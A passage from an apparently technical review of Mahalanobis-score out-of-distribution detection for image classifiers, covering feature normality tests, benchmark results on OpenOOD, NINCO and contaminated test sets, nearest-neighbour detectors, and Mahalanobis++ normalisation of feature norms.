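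In this example, a test along the diagonals would detect the departure from normality. The choice of directions also mattered for the CLIP features, whose excess kurtosis (a measure of tail weight that is zero for a Gaussian) averaged 0.02 along the network's own coordinates but 0.54 along the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. A Mahalanobis detector weights deviations along the eigenvectors, whereas the coordinate tests in the four earlier studies used the network's own coordinates. The size of the difference may not carry over to classifiers, because CLIP is trained differently and Ahnouch and Elaachak did not separate the images by class.

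Raina and Schmah also applied the Henze-Zirkler test to all ten logits together. The test rejected normality for every digit and, with 3,000 draws per image, for every image tested. The distribution of each logit on its own was consistent with a single peak, but clustering suggested that the joint distribution often had several peaks. The clustering evidence is weak, because splitting even a Gaussian sample into two clusters reduces the variance within each cluster.

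Joint tests are difficult to use on penultimate features. The Henze-Zirkler test needs an invertible covariance matrix, so it cannot test a CIFAR-100 class with 500 images and 512 features. With plenty of data, joint tests can be too sensitive. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) warns that Mardia's test, which uses multivariate skewness and kurtosis, can reject normality because of mild departures that do not affect the methods built on the features.

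The result also depends on the architecture. *DISCERN* (Segura-Kunsagi, Suárez-Díaz and colleagues, 2026) used statistical tests to choose a distribution for each class from several candidates. If no candidate passed, it chose the one that best predicted held-out data. This procedure selected Gaussians for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and distributions on a sphere for every class in both transformers.

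### Departures that affect detection

A small departure in each coordinate can have a large effect on the Mahalanobis distance if all the coordinates share it. Suppose a class has $d$ independent standard normal features, and each input's whole feature vector is multiplied by $\sqrt S$, where $S$ is a random number with mean 1 and variance $v$. The squared distance to the class mean still averages $d$, but its variance becomes

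$$\mathrm{Var}(D^2) = 2d + v\,d(d+2).$$

With 512 features and $v=0.05$, the standard deviation of the squared distance rises from 32 to 119. If OOD features differ from ID features only by a mean shift of 10 units, the AUROC falls from about 98% to 72%. The Mahalanobis score still ranks inputs by their density under the class, but ID distances vary so much that they overlap more with OOD distances.

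Tests of single coordinates would probably miss this, because each coordinate has an excess kurtosis of only 0.15. According to Ahnouch and Elaachak's formula, the Anderson-Darling test needs about 9,600 values to reject normality in a typical coordinate, more than any class in CIFAR-10 or ImageNet has.

The tails matter particularly because a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs lies there. *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) reports $W$ values above 0.97 for eight-dimensional features, but also heavy tails, which it attributes to outliers. It concludes that a Gaussian fits the bulk of the data well. That may be enough for matching distributions, but it doesn't establish how many ID inputs a detector would reject.

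Rabinowitz and colleagues likewise found a few validation images that deviate greatly from their class. They suggest that some come from data collection errors and others from classes with distinct subgroups, such as a baseball class that contains both balls and games. They consider this a minor issue for GHOST. In a Mahalanobis detector, such images can inflate the estimated variance and cause the detector to miss OOD inputs closer to the class mean.

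Testing each class separately for normality also cannot detect covariances that differ between classes. Two Gaussian classes with variances of 1 and 9 would both pass, but a detector that uses a shared variance of 5 gives them average squared Mahalanobis distances of 0.2 and 1.8 per feature instead of 1.

A more useful check is to compute the squared Mahalanobis distances from held-out ID features to their own class means. The spread and upper tail of these distances reflect joint structure that single coordinates can hide, and differences in their averages between classes can reveal unequal covariances. Classes with the same average distance can still have differently shaped distributions, so the check should also compare their variances along individual eigenvectors. Müller and Hein looked for violations in the feature norm, which is also a joint property. For any of these measures, the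 best reference is simulated Gaussian data with the same means, covariance and sample sizes, fitted in the same way, because even exactly Gaussian features give distances that depart from the chi-squared law when the covariance is poorly estimated.

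## 2022 to 2024: large benchmarks show uneven results

Through 2021, most evidence about the Mahalanobis score came from small images and from OOD datasets that each research group chose for itself. From 2022, researchers increasingly tested detectors on ImageNet and on many pretrained networks. The score was among the best detectors on some networks and little better than guessing on others.

### OpenOOD v1.5

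In 2022, Wang and colleagues tested ViM and its competitors on ImageNet, using both convolutional networks and transformers, and collected the OpenImage-O dataset for these tests. But Zhang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers and found that the choice of datasets was inconsistent and that some methods used the OOD test data for training or tuning.

OpenOOD v1.5 standardises the test sets and sets aside separate images for tuning. For the CIFAR datasets, the OOD tuning images come from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes that are not in the test sets. The benchmark leaves out the versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet with resizing artefacts. It also adds a harder setting in which corrupted or stylised pictures of the training classes still count as ID. On ImageNet, this setting lowered most detectors' near-OOD AUROC by more than 10 points.

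The table gives AUROCs in percent for networks that were standard at the time. The first three rows come from Zhang and colleagues, who showed their ViT-B/16 results only in a chart. The last row comes from *Prototype-based Optimal Transport for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), whose ResNet-50 results for these scores are within one percentage point of Zhang and colleagues' results.

| ID dataset and network | Near-OOD, softmax | Near-OOD, Mahalanobis | Near-OOD, relative | Far-OOD, softmax | Far-OOD, Mahalanobis | Far-OOD, relative |
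|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 88.03 | 84.20 | 89.80 | 90.73 | 89.72 | 92.20 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.27 | 58.69 | 80.15 | 77.76 | 69.39 | 82.92 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.02 | 55.44 | 76.99 | 85.23 | 74.25 | 86.38 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 73.56 | 78.97 | 80.04 | 86.03 | 92.58 | 92.59 |

On all three ResNets, the Mahalanobis score did worse than the largest softmax probability, and the relative score closed most or all of the gap. On ViT-B/16, the Mahalanobis score was clearly better than softmax and almost as good as the relative score. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports that the Mahalanobis score's far-OOD FPR95 was 30.0% on ViT-B/16 and 62.9% on ResNet-50. With softmax, ViT-B/16's near-OOD result was slightly worse than ResNet-50's, so the transformer was not simply easier to use for detection.

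The score also varied between training runs of the same network. Over three runs on CIFAR-10, its near-OOD AUROC had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, compared with 0.3 for the relative score.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that combines several layers, as the full 2018 detector did. It did worse than the penultimate features alone on every ID dataset, for both near-OOD and far-OOD inputs. Its near-OOD AUROC was 46.3% on CIFAR-100 and 49.7% on ImageNet, no better than guessing. In 2018, extra layers had helped when Lee and colleagues tuned the layer weights on the OOD dataset used for testing. That tuning may account for much of the earlier benefit, although the networks and test sets also differ. The single-layer score has no layer weights, so the choice of weights and the benchmark's stricter tuning rules can't explain its poor results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

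### ID images in OOD test sets

Errors in the test data could also make a detector look worse than it is. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the OOD datasets commonly used with ImageNet. They counted an image as ID if it showed an object from any of the 1,000 training classes, even in the background. Some datasets included whole categories that overlapped with ImageNet classes, such as "hayfield" with "hay". Other images happened to contain an ID object, such as a plane in a photograph of the sky.

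| OOD dataset | Images that are actually ID (%) |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5 |
| Species | 57.0 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6 |
| Textures | 25.6 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 |
| iNaturalist | 2.5 |

A good detector accepts these images, and the benchmark counts each one as an error. If a share $q$ of the test images is ID and these images score like other ID images, a detector with a true AUROC of $A$ gets a measured AUROC of

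$$A_{\text{measured}} = (1-q)A + \tfrac{q}{2}.$$

Contamination would then limit even a perfect detector to an AUROC of 79% on SSB-hard. The Mahalanobis score's 71.5% on ViT-B/16 would correspond to 86.7% on clean images, nearly the same as its 86.5% on the clean NINCO dataset. Contamination could explain why SSB-hard looked so much harder for this network.

In-distribution images in the OOD test sets cannot explain the Mahalanobis score's failure on ResNet-50. Such contamination pulls the AUROC towards 50%, but the score's AUROC on SSB-hard was below that, at 47.2%. On iNaturalist, where only 2.5% of the images are in-distribution, its AUROC was 63.7%, compared with 96.0% on ViT-B/16.

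Contamination also distorts comparisons between detectors. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the ID images from their Species sample, a vision transformer's FPR95 fell by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis score and by 25.6 points with softmax. The Mahalanobis score's advantage over softmax had therefore looked smaller on the uncleaned data than it was.

Researchers built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") to exclude objects from ImageNet's classes, and they checked every image themselves. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still describes NINCO as a reliable benchmark, along with the later and larger ImageNet-OOD, which was also curated by hand.

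### The same score on different networks

Bitterwolf and colleagues averaged the FPR95 over NINCO's 64 OOD classes. They also generated 17 sets of simple synthetic images, such as noise, stripes and plain colours, which any good detector should reject. Each set is a test, which a detector fails if it accepts more than 10% of the images. The table shows five networks with similar accuracy, all pretrained on additional data. The figures are percentages, except for the number of failed tests.

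| Network | ImageNet accuracy | FPR95, softmax | FPR95, Mahalanobis | FPR95, relative | Synthetic tests failed, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 51.9 | 27.5 | 31.2 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 86.3 | 47.2 | 49.6 | 42.4 | 4 |
| SwinV2-B | 86.3 | 51.1 | 62.8 | 53.8 | 13 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 85.6 | 50.7 | 62.9 | 51.6 | 0 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 86.8 | 63.2 | 87.4 | 68.7 | 15 |

The Mahalanobis score on ViT-B was the best of all the tested combinations of network and score, but on the other four networks it did worse than softmax. The comparison also depends on the metric. On SwinV2-B, the Mahalanobis score had a higher (worse) FPR95 than softmax but also a higher (better) AUROC, 88.0% against 86.3%.

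Architecture alone does not explain the ViT's success. DeiT3-B is a ViT-B trained with a different method. Its accuracy was slightly higher, at 86.7%, but its FPR95 with the Mahalanobis score was 53.9%. Four ViT-B networks with CLIP pretraining had FPR95s between 52.6% and 57.7%, and a ViT-B trained only on ImageNet had 60.0%.

Even the best combination failed on some classes. It wrongly accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which the network often confused with sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, which the network confused with bagels. A ViT trained on the larger ImageNet-21K recognised 92% of the same fur seal images, so the images contain enough information to tell fur seals from sea lions.

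More surprisingly, the Mahalanobis score on a ConvNeXt-B without additional pretraining accepted every black, white, grey and single-coloured synthetic image, while softmax rejected them all. A camera fault could produce such images. On the pretrained SwinV2-B, a score that uses only the angle between a feature vector and the class means passed all 17 tests. This fits Müller and Hein's later explanation based on feature length.

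Some models passed all 17 of these tests with the Mahalanobis score but still did poorly on photographs. The FPR95 on NINCO was 62.9% for EfficientNetV2-M and 83.5% for BiT-S, a large ResNet trained only on ImageNet.

### Nearest neighbours instead of Gaussians

If non-Gaussian features cause the failures, a detector that makes no assumption about their shape should do better. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, proposed one after a Henze-Zirkler test had rejected normality for the features of each class. Their detector stores the training features, scales each to length one, and finds the distance from a test feature to its $k$-th nearest stored neighbour:

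$$\tilde z = \frac{z}{\|z\|}, \qquad S_k(x) = -\left\|\tilde z-\tilde z_{(k)}\right\|,$$

where $\tilde z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest training feature. They used $k=50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k=1{,}000$ for ImageNet. If the distance is small, $k$ training features lie within a small region around the input, so their density there is high. The detector needs no class labels, and a class can have any shape or consist of several clusters.

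Sun and colleagues prove that a threshold on this distance gives the same decisions as the ideal rule based on the estimated density. They still assume that OOD inputs are spread evenly outside the dense ID regions, which is not true of near-OOD inputs.

The method depends on L2 normalisation. The squared distance between two vectors of length one is $2-2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so only their directions matter. Sun and colleagues observed that ID features tend to be longer than OOD features, so without normalisation the distances between ID features can be large. On an ImageNet network, the detector had an average FPR95 of 38.5% with normalisation. Without it, the rate was 61 points higher, so the detector accepted nearly every OOD image. A Mahalanobis detector on the same network had an FPR95 of 63.2%, so dropping the Gaussian assumption without normalising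 the features would have made detection worse.

That network learned its features with a contrastive loss, which draws images of the same class together. The next table gives FPR95s in percent for networks trained with cross-entropy.

| ID dataset and network | OOD dataset | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | SVHN | 9.2 | 28.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | iSUN | 6.0 | 24.7 |
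| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Textures | 23.2 | 26.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | LSUN | 67.7 | 18.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Places365 | 83.5 | 47.8 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | iNaturalist | 97.0 | 59.8 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | SUN | 98.5 | 68.9 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Places | 98.4 | 78.2 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Textures | 55.8 | 10.9 |

The nearest-neighbour detector did better than the Mahalanobis detector on average for both ID datasets, and by a wide margin on ImageNet. Sun and colleagues attribute the Mahalanobis detector's weakness on ImageNet to the larger number of classes and more complex data, which make Gaussian classes less plausible. But the nearest-neighbour detector also normalises the features, which Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector does not, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the gain comes from dropping the Gaussian assumption.

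On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector did better than the nearest-neighbour detector on three of the five OOD datasets, including SVHN. This is probably because the nearest-neighbour score has no inverse-covariance weighting, so a small displacement in a low-variance direction hardly changes it. Kamoi and Kobayashi had found that such directions were enough to detect SVHN.

The detector also needs more memory. Storing all the ResNet-50 features for ImageNet takes about 10 gigabytes, compared with 25 megabytes for the class means and shared covariance. But a random 1% of the features worked almost as well, with an FPR95 of 39.2% instead of 38.5% on the contrastive network.

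Later comparisons did not consistently favour either nearest neighbours or the relative score. In OpenOOD v1.5, the two had almost the same near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the relative score did better on near-OOD inputs (77.0% against 71.1%), while nearest neighbours did better on far-OOD inputs (90.2% against 86.4%). The relative score still uses Gaussians, so a detector can keep them and avoid much of the Mahalanobis score's weakness.

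Results for vision transformers conflict. Sun and colleagues found nearest neighbours better than the Mahalanobis score on all four OOD datasets they tested with ViT-B/16. On NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues found the Mahalanobis score better for their best ViT, with an FPR95 of 27.5% against 62.7% for nearest neighbours. The test images differed between the two studies, and the networks' training may have differed too. Contamination also makes the Places result hard to interpret. If 59.5% of those images are ID, a perfect detector would have an FPR95 of about 56.5%, which is the figure Sun and colleagues report for nearest neighbours. A detector can reach that figure by recognising every OOD image or by wrongly rejecting many ID images. Contamination does not settle the conflict, since nearest neighbours also did better on iNaturalist, which has very few ID images.

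### Similar accuracy, different results

Of the benchmark results, the differences between networks on NINCO are the least likely to come from flaws in the evaluation. The images are clean, and the Mahalanobis score is computed from each network's penultimate features without tuning on OOD data. Estimation error is also negligible, because the factor $\sqrt{1-d/\nu}$ is 0.999 with 2,048 features and more than a million training images.

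Pretraining could have given some networks an unfair advantage, because ImageNet-21K includes many of NINCO's OOD classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues found no substantial difference in how much pretraining helped between the classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K and those that do not. ViT-B, ConvNeXt-B, SwinV2-B and EfficientNetV2-M were all pretrained on ImageNet-21K, yet their FPR95s with the Mahalanobis score ranged from 27.5% to 62.9%.

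The cause must therefore lie largely in the features, but non-Gaussian classes are only one possibility. The classes could have different covariances, or test features could spread differently from training features. OOD features could also lie closer to the class means in some networks than in others, even if the classes are equally Gaussian. Noise in directions that all classes share explains part of the gap, since the relative score lowered SwinV2-B's FPR95 by 9 points, but SwinV2-B was still far behind ViT-B. Bitterwolf and colleagues attributed the ViT's lead to a favourably structured feature space but did not identify the structure, so it remained unclear why the same formula worked so well on one network and so badly on another with similar accuracy.

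## 2025: feature norms and Mahalanobis++

Müller and Hein proposed in 2025 that the Mahalanobis score fails on some networks because the norms of their feature vectors vary too much. If the classes were Gaussian with the fitted means and covariance, the norms would be nearly constant within each class. Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its norm before fitting and scoring. It improved detection on 41 of 44 ImageNet networks.

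The paper's main example is a SwinV2-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a different checkpoint from the one in Bitterwolf and colleagues' comparison. It classifies 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly, but its FPR95 on NINCO with the Mahalanobis score is 58.2%. A ViT-B trained with augreg, a carefully tuned combination of data augmentation and regularisation, is less accurate (84.5%) but has an FPR95 of 31.3%.

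### How much a Gaussian norm varies

If a feature vector has 1,024 independent Gaussian components with mean 0 and variance 1, its squared norm follows a chi-squared distribution with mean 1,024 and a standard deviation of about 45. The norm itself is therefore about 32, with a standard deviation of about $45/(2\times 32) \approx 0.7$, and about 95% of the vectors have norms between 30.6 and 33.4.

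For a Gaussian class with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the general formulas are

$$\mathbb E\|z\|^2 = \operatorname{tr}\Sigma + \|\mu\|^2, \qquad \mathrm{Var}\,\|z\|^2 = 2\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2) + 4\mu^\top\Sigma\mu .$$

If the class in the example had a mean of length 32 instead of 0, the norm would average about 45 with a standard deviation of 0.9. Müller and Hein combine these formulas with Chebyshev's inequality to bound the probability that the squared norm is far from its average.

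Even with many features, the norm could vary widely within a Gaussian class if a single direction held all the variance. To test for this, Müller and Hein drew samples from the Gaussians they had fitted to SwinV2-B features, using the real class means and shared covariance. The simulated norms varied little within each class. The norms of the training features varied much more, both within and between classes, and had heavy tails.

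Of four ViT-B networks with different training, only augreg had feature norms that behaved roughly as the Gaussian model predicts. Augreg2 was fine-tuned from the same pretrained checkpoint as augreg, with a different learning rate and different augmentations. It was slightly more accurate, but its norms varied strongly. Layer normalisation does not prevent this, because the learned rescaling that follows it can make the norms differ again.

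### Tails and class variances

Müller and Hein also used quantile plots to check the shape of the feature distributions. They subtracted the class mean from each training feature, divided by the standard deviation, and compared the quantiles along three directions with those of a normal distribution. Gaussian data would follow a diagonal line. Features from SwinV2-B and DeiT3-B had much heavier tails, while those from the augreg ViT stayed close to the line.

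These plots pool the classes after centring each one, so unequal class variances can produce heavy tails even if every class is Gaussian. If half the classes had a variance of 0.5 and the other half 1.5, the pooled features would have an excess kurtosis of 0.75. The plots are therefore evidence against Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, but they cannot show whether the classes are non-Gaussian, have different covariances, or both.

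A separate measure tests the shared covariance. For class $i$ with covariance $\hat\Sigma_i$, let

$$A_i = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(\hat\Sigma_i-\hat\Sigma)\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}.$$

After whitening, the shared variance is 1 in every direction. For a unit vector $u$, the number $u^\top A_i u$ is therefore the relative difference between the class's variance and the shared one. Averaging its square over all directions gives

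$$\mathbb E_u\!\left[(u^\top A_i u)^2\right] = \frac{2\operatorname{tr}(A_i^2)+\operatorname{tr}(A_i)^2}{d(d+2)},$$

and Müller and Hein average this over all classes. Zero would mean that every class has the shared covariance.

| Network | Original features | L2-normalised features |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| DeiT3-B | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| ViT-B, augreg | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The square root of the measure gives the typical size of the differences, which is 51% for SwinV2-B and 22% for the augreg ViT. Sampling error can't explain either figure, because with 1,300 images from a Gaussian class it would add only about 0.0015 to the measure. So even the augreg ViT's classes do not share exactly the same covariance.

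The measure responds mainly to differences in overall spread. A class with 50% more variance than the shared estimate in every direction contributes 0.25. A class with 50% more variance in half of 1,024 directions and 50% less in the other half contributes only 0.0005, because a random direction mixes the two halves. Müller and Hein also compared class variances along one high-variance and one low-variance eigenvector, and normalisation again brought them closer to the shared variance on every network shown except the augreg ViT.

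### Why short features look familiar

On SwinV2-B, images with longer feature vectors had larger Mahalanobis distances, whether they were ID or OOD. To see why, whiten the features and write an input's feature vector as $m+e$, where $m$ is the mean of a class and $e$ is the displacement from it. If $e$ is perpendicular to $m$, multiplying the feature vector by $t$ changes its squared distance from the class mean to

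$$\|t(m+e)-m\|^2 = (1-t)^2\|m\|^2+t^2\|e\|^2 .$$

Suppose there are 1,024 features, with $\|m\|^2=400$ and $\|e\|^2=1{,}400$ for an OOD input. The detector accepts squared distances up to about 1,100.

| Factor $t$ | Squared distance | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,000 | Reject |
| 1 | 1,400 | Reject |
| 0.5 | 450 | Accept |
| 0 | 400 | Accept |

Shrinking the vector moves it away from the class mean along $m$, but it also shrinks the deviations in the other directions, which contribute more to the distance. A vector at the origin is 20 units from the class mean, whereas members of the class are typically 32 units away.

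Müller and Hein found this pattern in SwinV2-B by multiplying the features of NINCO images by a constant, without changing the detector or the ID features. When they doubled the features, the detector accepted none of the images. When they shortened the features to about half their original length, it accepted all of them, and it still did when every feature vector was zero.

This explains why a detector can mistake blank images for in-distribution ones. Black or single-coloured images have little variation, which often leads to small activations and short feature vectors. Müller and Hein confirmed that noise and other simple synthetic images have fairly short feature vectors in most of the networks they examined.

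The explanation is less direct for photographs. NINCO features often had larger norms than ImageNet features, which should make them easier to detect. But norms vary within both datasets, so NINCO features with small norms can still have smaller distances than ImageNet features with large norms. Müller and Hein attribute the strong correlation between norm and distance to differences in average norm between classes.

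### Normalising before fitting

Mahalanobis++ replaces each feature vector $z$ with $z/\|z\|$, estimates the class means and shared covariance from the normalised training features, and normalises test features too. The method has no settings to tune. Nearest-neighbour detectors already used this L2 normalisation, and so did some Mahalanobis detectors for networks trained with normalised features. Müller and Hein applied it to the Mahalanobis score on networks trained without it.

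Normalisation can equalise class variances. Suppose two equally common classes have the same spread of directions, but all vectors have length 10 in the first class and length 20 in the second. The second class has four times the variance. Relative to the shared covariance, the variances are 0.4 and 1.6, so the deviation measure is 0.36 if the two covariances have the same shape. After normalisation, the variances are equal and the measure is zero.

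After normalisation, the wrongly rejected ID images also came from more classes. With a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, SwinV2-B's rejected images came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before normalisation and 728 after it. Random rejections would have come from about 923 classes, so the detector still rejected images from some classes more often than from others.

The next table gives average FPR95s in percent, with the relative Mahalanobis score for comparison. The ImageNet results cover 44 networks, the CIFAR-10 results five and the CIFAR-100 results eight.

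| ID dataset and OOD data | Mahalanobis | Normalised Mahalanobis | Relative | Normalised relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, NINCO | 53.8 | 42.9 | 49.2 | 43.2 |
| ImageNet, near-OOD | 62.5 | 52.9 | 58.8 | 53.3 |
| ImageNet, far-OOD | 29.1 | 23.0 | 30.5 | 29.3 |
| ImageNet, all five datasets | 42.5 | 34.9 | 41.8 | 38.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 33.8 | 24.5 | 33.9 | 35.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.5 | 44.1 | 56.5 | 56.5 |

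Over the five ImageNet test sets, the normalised Mahalanobis score had the lowest average FPR95 of the 16 scores that Müller and Hein compared. It was best on 30 of the 44 networks. ViM, the best method outside the Mahalanobis family, averaged 41.9%.

On CIFAR-100, normalisation lowered the FPR95 of all eight networks. The reduction was 14.1 percentage points for a SwinV2-S but only 2.1 for a 34-layer ResNet. Müller and Hein describe the gains on CIFAR-100 as smaller than those on ImageNet, although the average reduction in FPR95 was slightly larger on CIFAR-100, at 8.4 points against 7.6.

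The relative score gained much less from normalisation. On ImageNet it improved on 39 of 44 networks, by 2.9 points on average, but on the CIFAR datasets it did not improve on average. A likely reason is that longer features increase both the class distance and the marginal distance, so subtracting one from the other already removes some of the effect of length. The relative score's near-OOD FPR95 was 3.7 points lower than the ordinary score's before normalisation, and nearly equal to it afterwards.

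Normalisation also helped with the synthetic images from NINCO. ConvNeXtV2-B, SwinV2-B and a ViT-B with CLIP pretraining failed 5, 10 and 14 of the 17 tests before normalisation and none after it. Across all 39 networks with published results, the average number of failures fell from 9.1 to 3.3. But without additional pretraining, a ConvNeXt-B still failed 15 tests, down from 16, and a DeiT3-B failed 15, up from 14. Short features therefore can't be the only reason detectors accept such images.

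The average gain depends on which networks are included. One contrastively trained ResNet-50 improved so much that leaving it out reduces the average gain on ImageNet from 7.6 to 6.6 points. Janiak and colleagues tested 12 vision transformers on the same five datasets and found a much smaller improvement, from 37.2% to 36.0%. They also found that dividing features by a power of their norm, instead of the norm itself, works better on some networks.

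### Networks that did not benefit

Normalisation increased the average FPR95 over the five datasets for two augreg transformers and a ResNet-50. The table shows FPR95s in percent for these three networks and some comparisons.

| Network | NINCO, original | NINCO, normalised | Five datasets, original | Five datasets, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 58.2 | 31.3 | 41.6 | 26.7 |
| ViT-B, augreg | 31.3 | 35.7 | 25.7 | 28.3 |
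| ViT-L, augreg | 24.2 | 28.9 | 21.0 | 23.9 |
| ViT-B, augreg2 | 69.8 | 45.9 | 54.2 | 38.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 69.9 | 61.0 | 49.5 | 52.0 |
| ResNet-50, contrastive | 98.3 | 59.6 | 95.5 | 44.5 |

The two augreg transformers already had stable norms, fairly Gaussian quantile plots and no correlation between norm and Mahalanobis score, so normalisation had little to correct. The augreg2 network, which had lost these properties in fine-tuning, improved by 16 points on average. Müller and Hein do not know which part of the augreg training scheme produces features with these properties.

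Normalisation lowered ResNet-50's FPR95 on near-OOD images from 75.5% to 65.4%, but raised it on far-OOD images from 32.2% to 43.0%. Feature length may help identify far-OOD images in this network, in which case normalisation discards useful information. The pattern is stronger with the relative score, where normalisation raised FPR95 on far-OOD images by 15 to 23 points for ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152.

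The contrastive ResNet-50 is the opposite case. Its training loss compared only the directions of features and did not directly constrain their lengths. The original Mahalanobis score still used those lengths, and it accepted almost every OOD image, with an FPR95 of 95.5%. Normalisation lowered this to 44.5%. It also lowered the FPR95 of a contrastively trained ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 from 93.8% to 63.5%.

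### A better Gaussian fit, or no norm

Normalising the features removes their norm from the score and changes how well the Gaussian model fits. Müller and Hein emphasise both effects, while later papers have tended to emphasise one. *MahaVar* describes the normalised features as closer to the Gaussian assumptions. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) says only that normalisation removes the score's dependence on the norm.

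Normalised features can be closer to Gaussian than the original features, but they cannot be exactly Gaussian. They all lie on a sphere of radius 1, and a Gaussian with an invertible covariance has zero probability of producing a vector of exactly that length. Samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian can still lie close to a sphere. In the example with 1,024 features, the standard deviation of the norm was only 2% of its average.

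The straighter quantile plots are weak evidence of joint normality. *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (Dümbgen and Zerial, 2011) shows that when data vectors are mostly almost perpendicular to one another, most one-dimensional projections look like a mixture of Gaussians centred at zero, with variances set by the vectors' squared lengths. If the lengths are nearly equal, the mixture reduces to a single Gaussian. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (Meckes, 2008) gives bounds for finite datasets, with the corners of a cube as an example. In 1,024 dimensions, vectors in which each entry is 1 or −1 have the same length, and most of their projections look Gaussian even though the vectors lie only at the corners of a cube.

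Making the feature lengths more similar can therefore straighten the quantile plots whatever the joint distribution. Normalised features still lie at different distances from their class means, but differences in length no longer contribute to that variation. The theorem concerns randomly chosen directions, so projections onto particular eigenvectors can still reveal non-Gaussian structure. The lower variance deviations are also limited evidence of what caused the gain, because normalisation changes them at the same time as it removes the norm from the score.

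The experiment that rescaled NINCO features is more informative about the norm because it changed only the length of the OOD features and kept the fitted Gaussians fixed. It shows that length alone can determine whether SwinV2-B's detector accepts an image. But this sensitivity need not come from non-Gaussian features, since the calculation with $\|m\|^2=400$ gives the same pattern for a perfectly Gaussian class.

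Normalisation can improve detection even when it makes the Gaussian fit worse. Suppose a class has 1,024 independent Gaussian features with variance 1 and a mean vector of length 20. Its members have an average squared Mahalanobis distance of 1,024 from the mean. A blank image whose feature vector has length 2 and is perpendicular to the mean has a squared distance of only 404, so the detector accepts it. Normalising the features and refitting the detector leaves the class average at 1,024 but raises the blank image's squared distance to about 2,070, so the detector rejects it. The original features were exactly Gaussian and the normalised ones are not, so the improvement comes entirely from removing the norm.

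Comparing detectors that ignore the feature norm shows what the covariance matrix adds. The cosine score uses the largest cosine between a feature vector and any of the vectors representing the classes. Like the nearest-neighbour detector, it ignores the norm and uses no covariance matrix. The table gives FPR95s on NINCO in percent.

| Network | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | Cosine | Normalised Mahalanobis |
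|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 58.2 | 57.2 | 45.9 | 31.3 |
| ViT-B, augreg | 31.3 | 67.7 | 53.4 | 35.7 |
| ResNet-50, contrastive | 98.3 | 65.8 | 58.9 | 59.6 |

The cosine score also ignores the feature norm, so comparing it with the normalised Mahalanobis score shows whether the covariance still helps after normalisation. On the contrastive ResNet-50, the cosine score does as well, so removing the norm can account for the whole gain. On SwinV2-B, the normalised Mahalanobis score is 15 points better. Across the 44 networks, a detector based on cosines or normalised nearest neighbours beat it on only two. The covariance is therefore useful after normalisation, but the earlier results on low-variance directions showed that this does not require Gaussian classes.

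Networks whose classes match the shared covariance more closely do not consistently detect OOD images better, which suggests that a better fit is not the main cause. Müller and Hein report the variance deviation for 11 networks. Its correlation with the FPR95 on NINCO is only 0.16 before normalisation and −0.35 after, so after normalisation a closer match goes with slightly worse detection. The pretrained ConvNeXtV2-B has the largest deviation of the 11 after normalisation, 0.18, but the lowest FPR95, 22.4%. These networks differ in many other ways, which could hide a real effect of the fit.

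Changes within each network are a fairer test. The reduction in variance deviation has a correlation of 0.64 with the reduction in FPR95, as expected if a better fit improves detection, but the correlation falls to 0.34 without the augreg ViT. Detection can also change without a visible change in fit. The augreg ViT's FPR95 on NINCO rose by 4.4 points, although its variance deviation stayed at 0.05 and its quantile plots hardly changed.

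*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) ranks the entries of each feature vector by size and replaces them with a fixed list of reference values, so all vectors have the same norm and contain the same values in different orders. This worked better than L2 normalisation for both the ordinary and the relative Mahalanobis score. Both methods equalise the norms, which suggests that the additional gain comes from other changes to the features. The gain is not evidence for a Gaussian fit, because vectors containing the same values can take only finitely many positions.

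A more direct test would correct the unequal class variances but leave the norm in the score, for example by dividing the squared distances to each class by the average squared distance of that class's own training features. If this recovered most of Mahalanobis++'s gain on SwinV2-B, the unequal variances would be the likely cause, but if it recovered little, the gain would have to come from variation in the norm within classes or from removing the norm itself.

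## 2025 to 2026: which feature geometry makes the detector work

Even with L2 normalisation, the detector's performance differed widely between networks. Janiak et al. (ICML 2026) looked for properties of the training features that predict how well the detector works. They found a strong predictor, but it is unclear whether it is a cause.

### Pretraining and the choice of score

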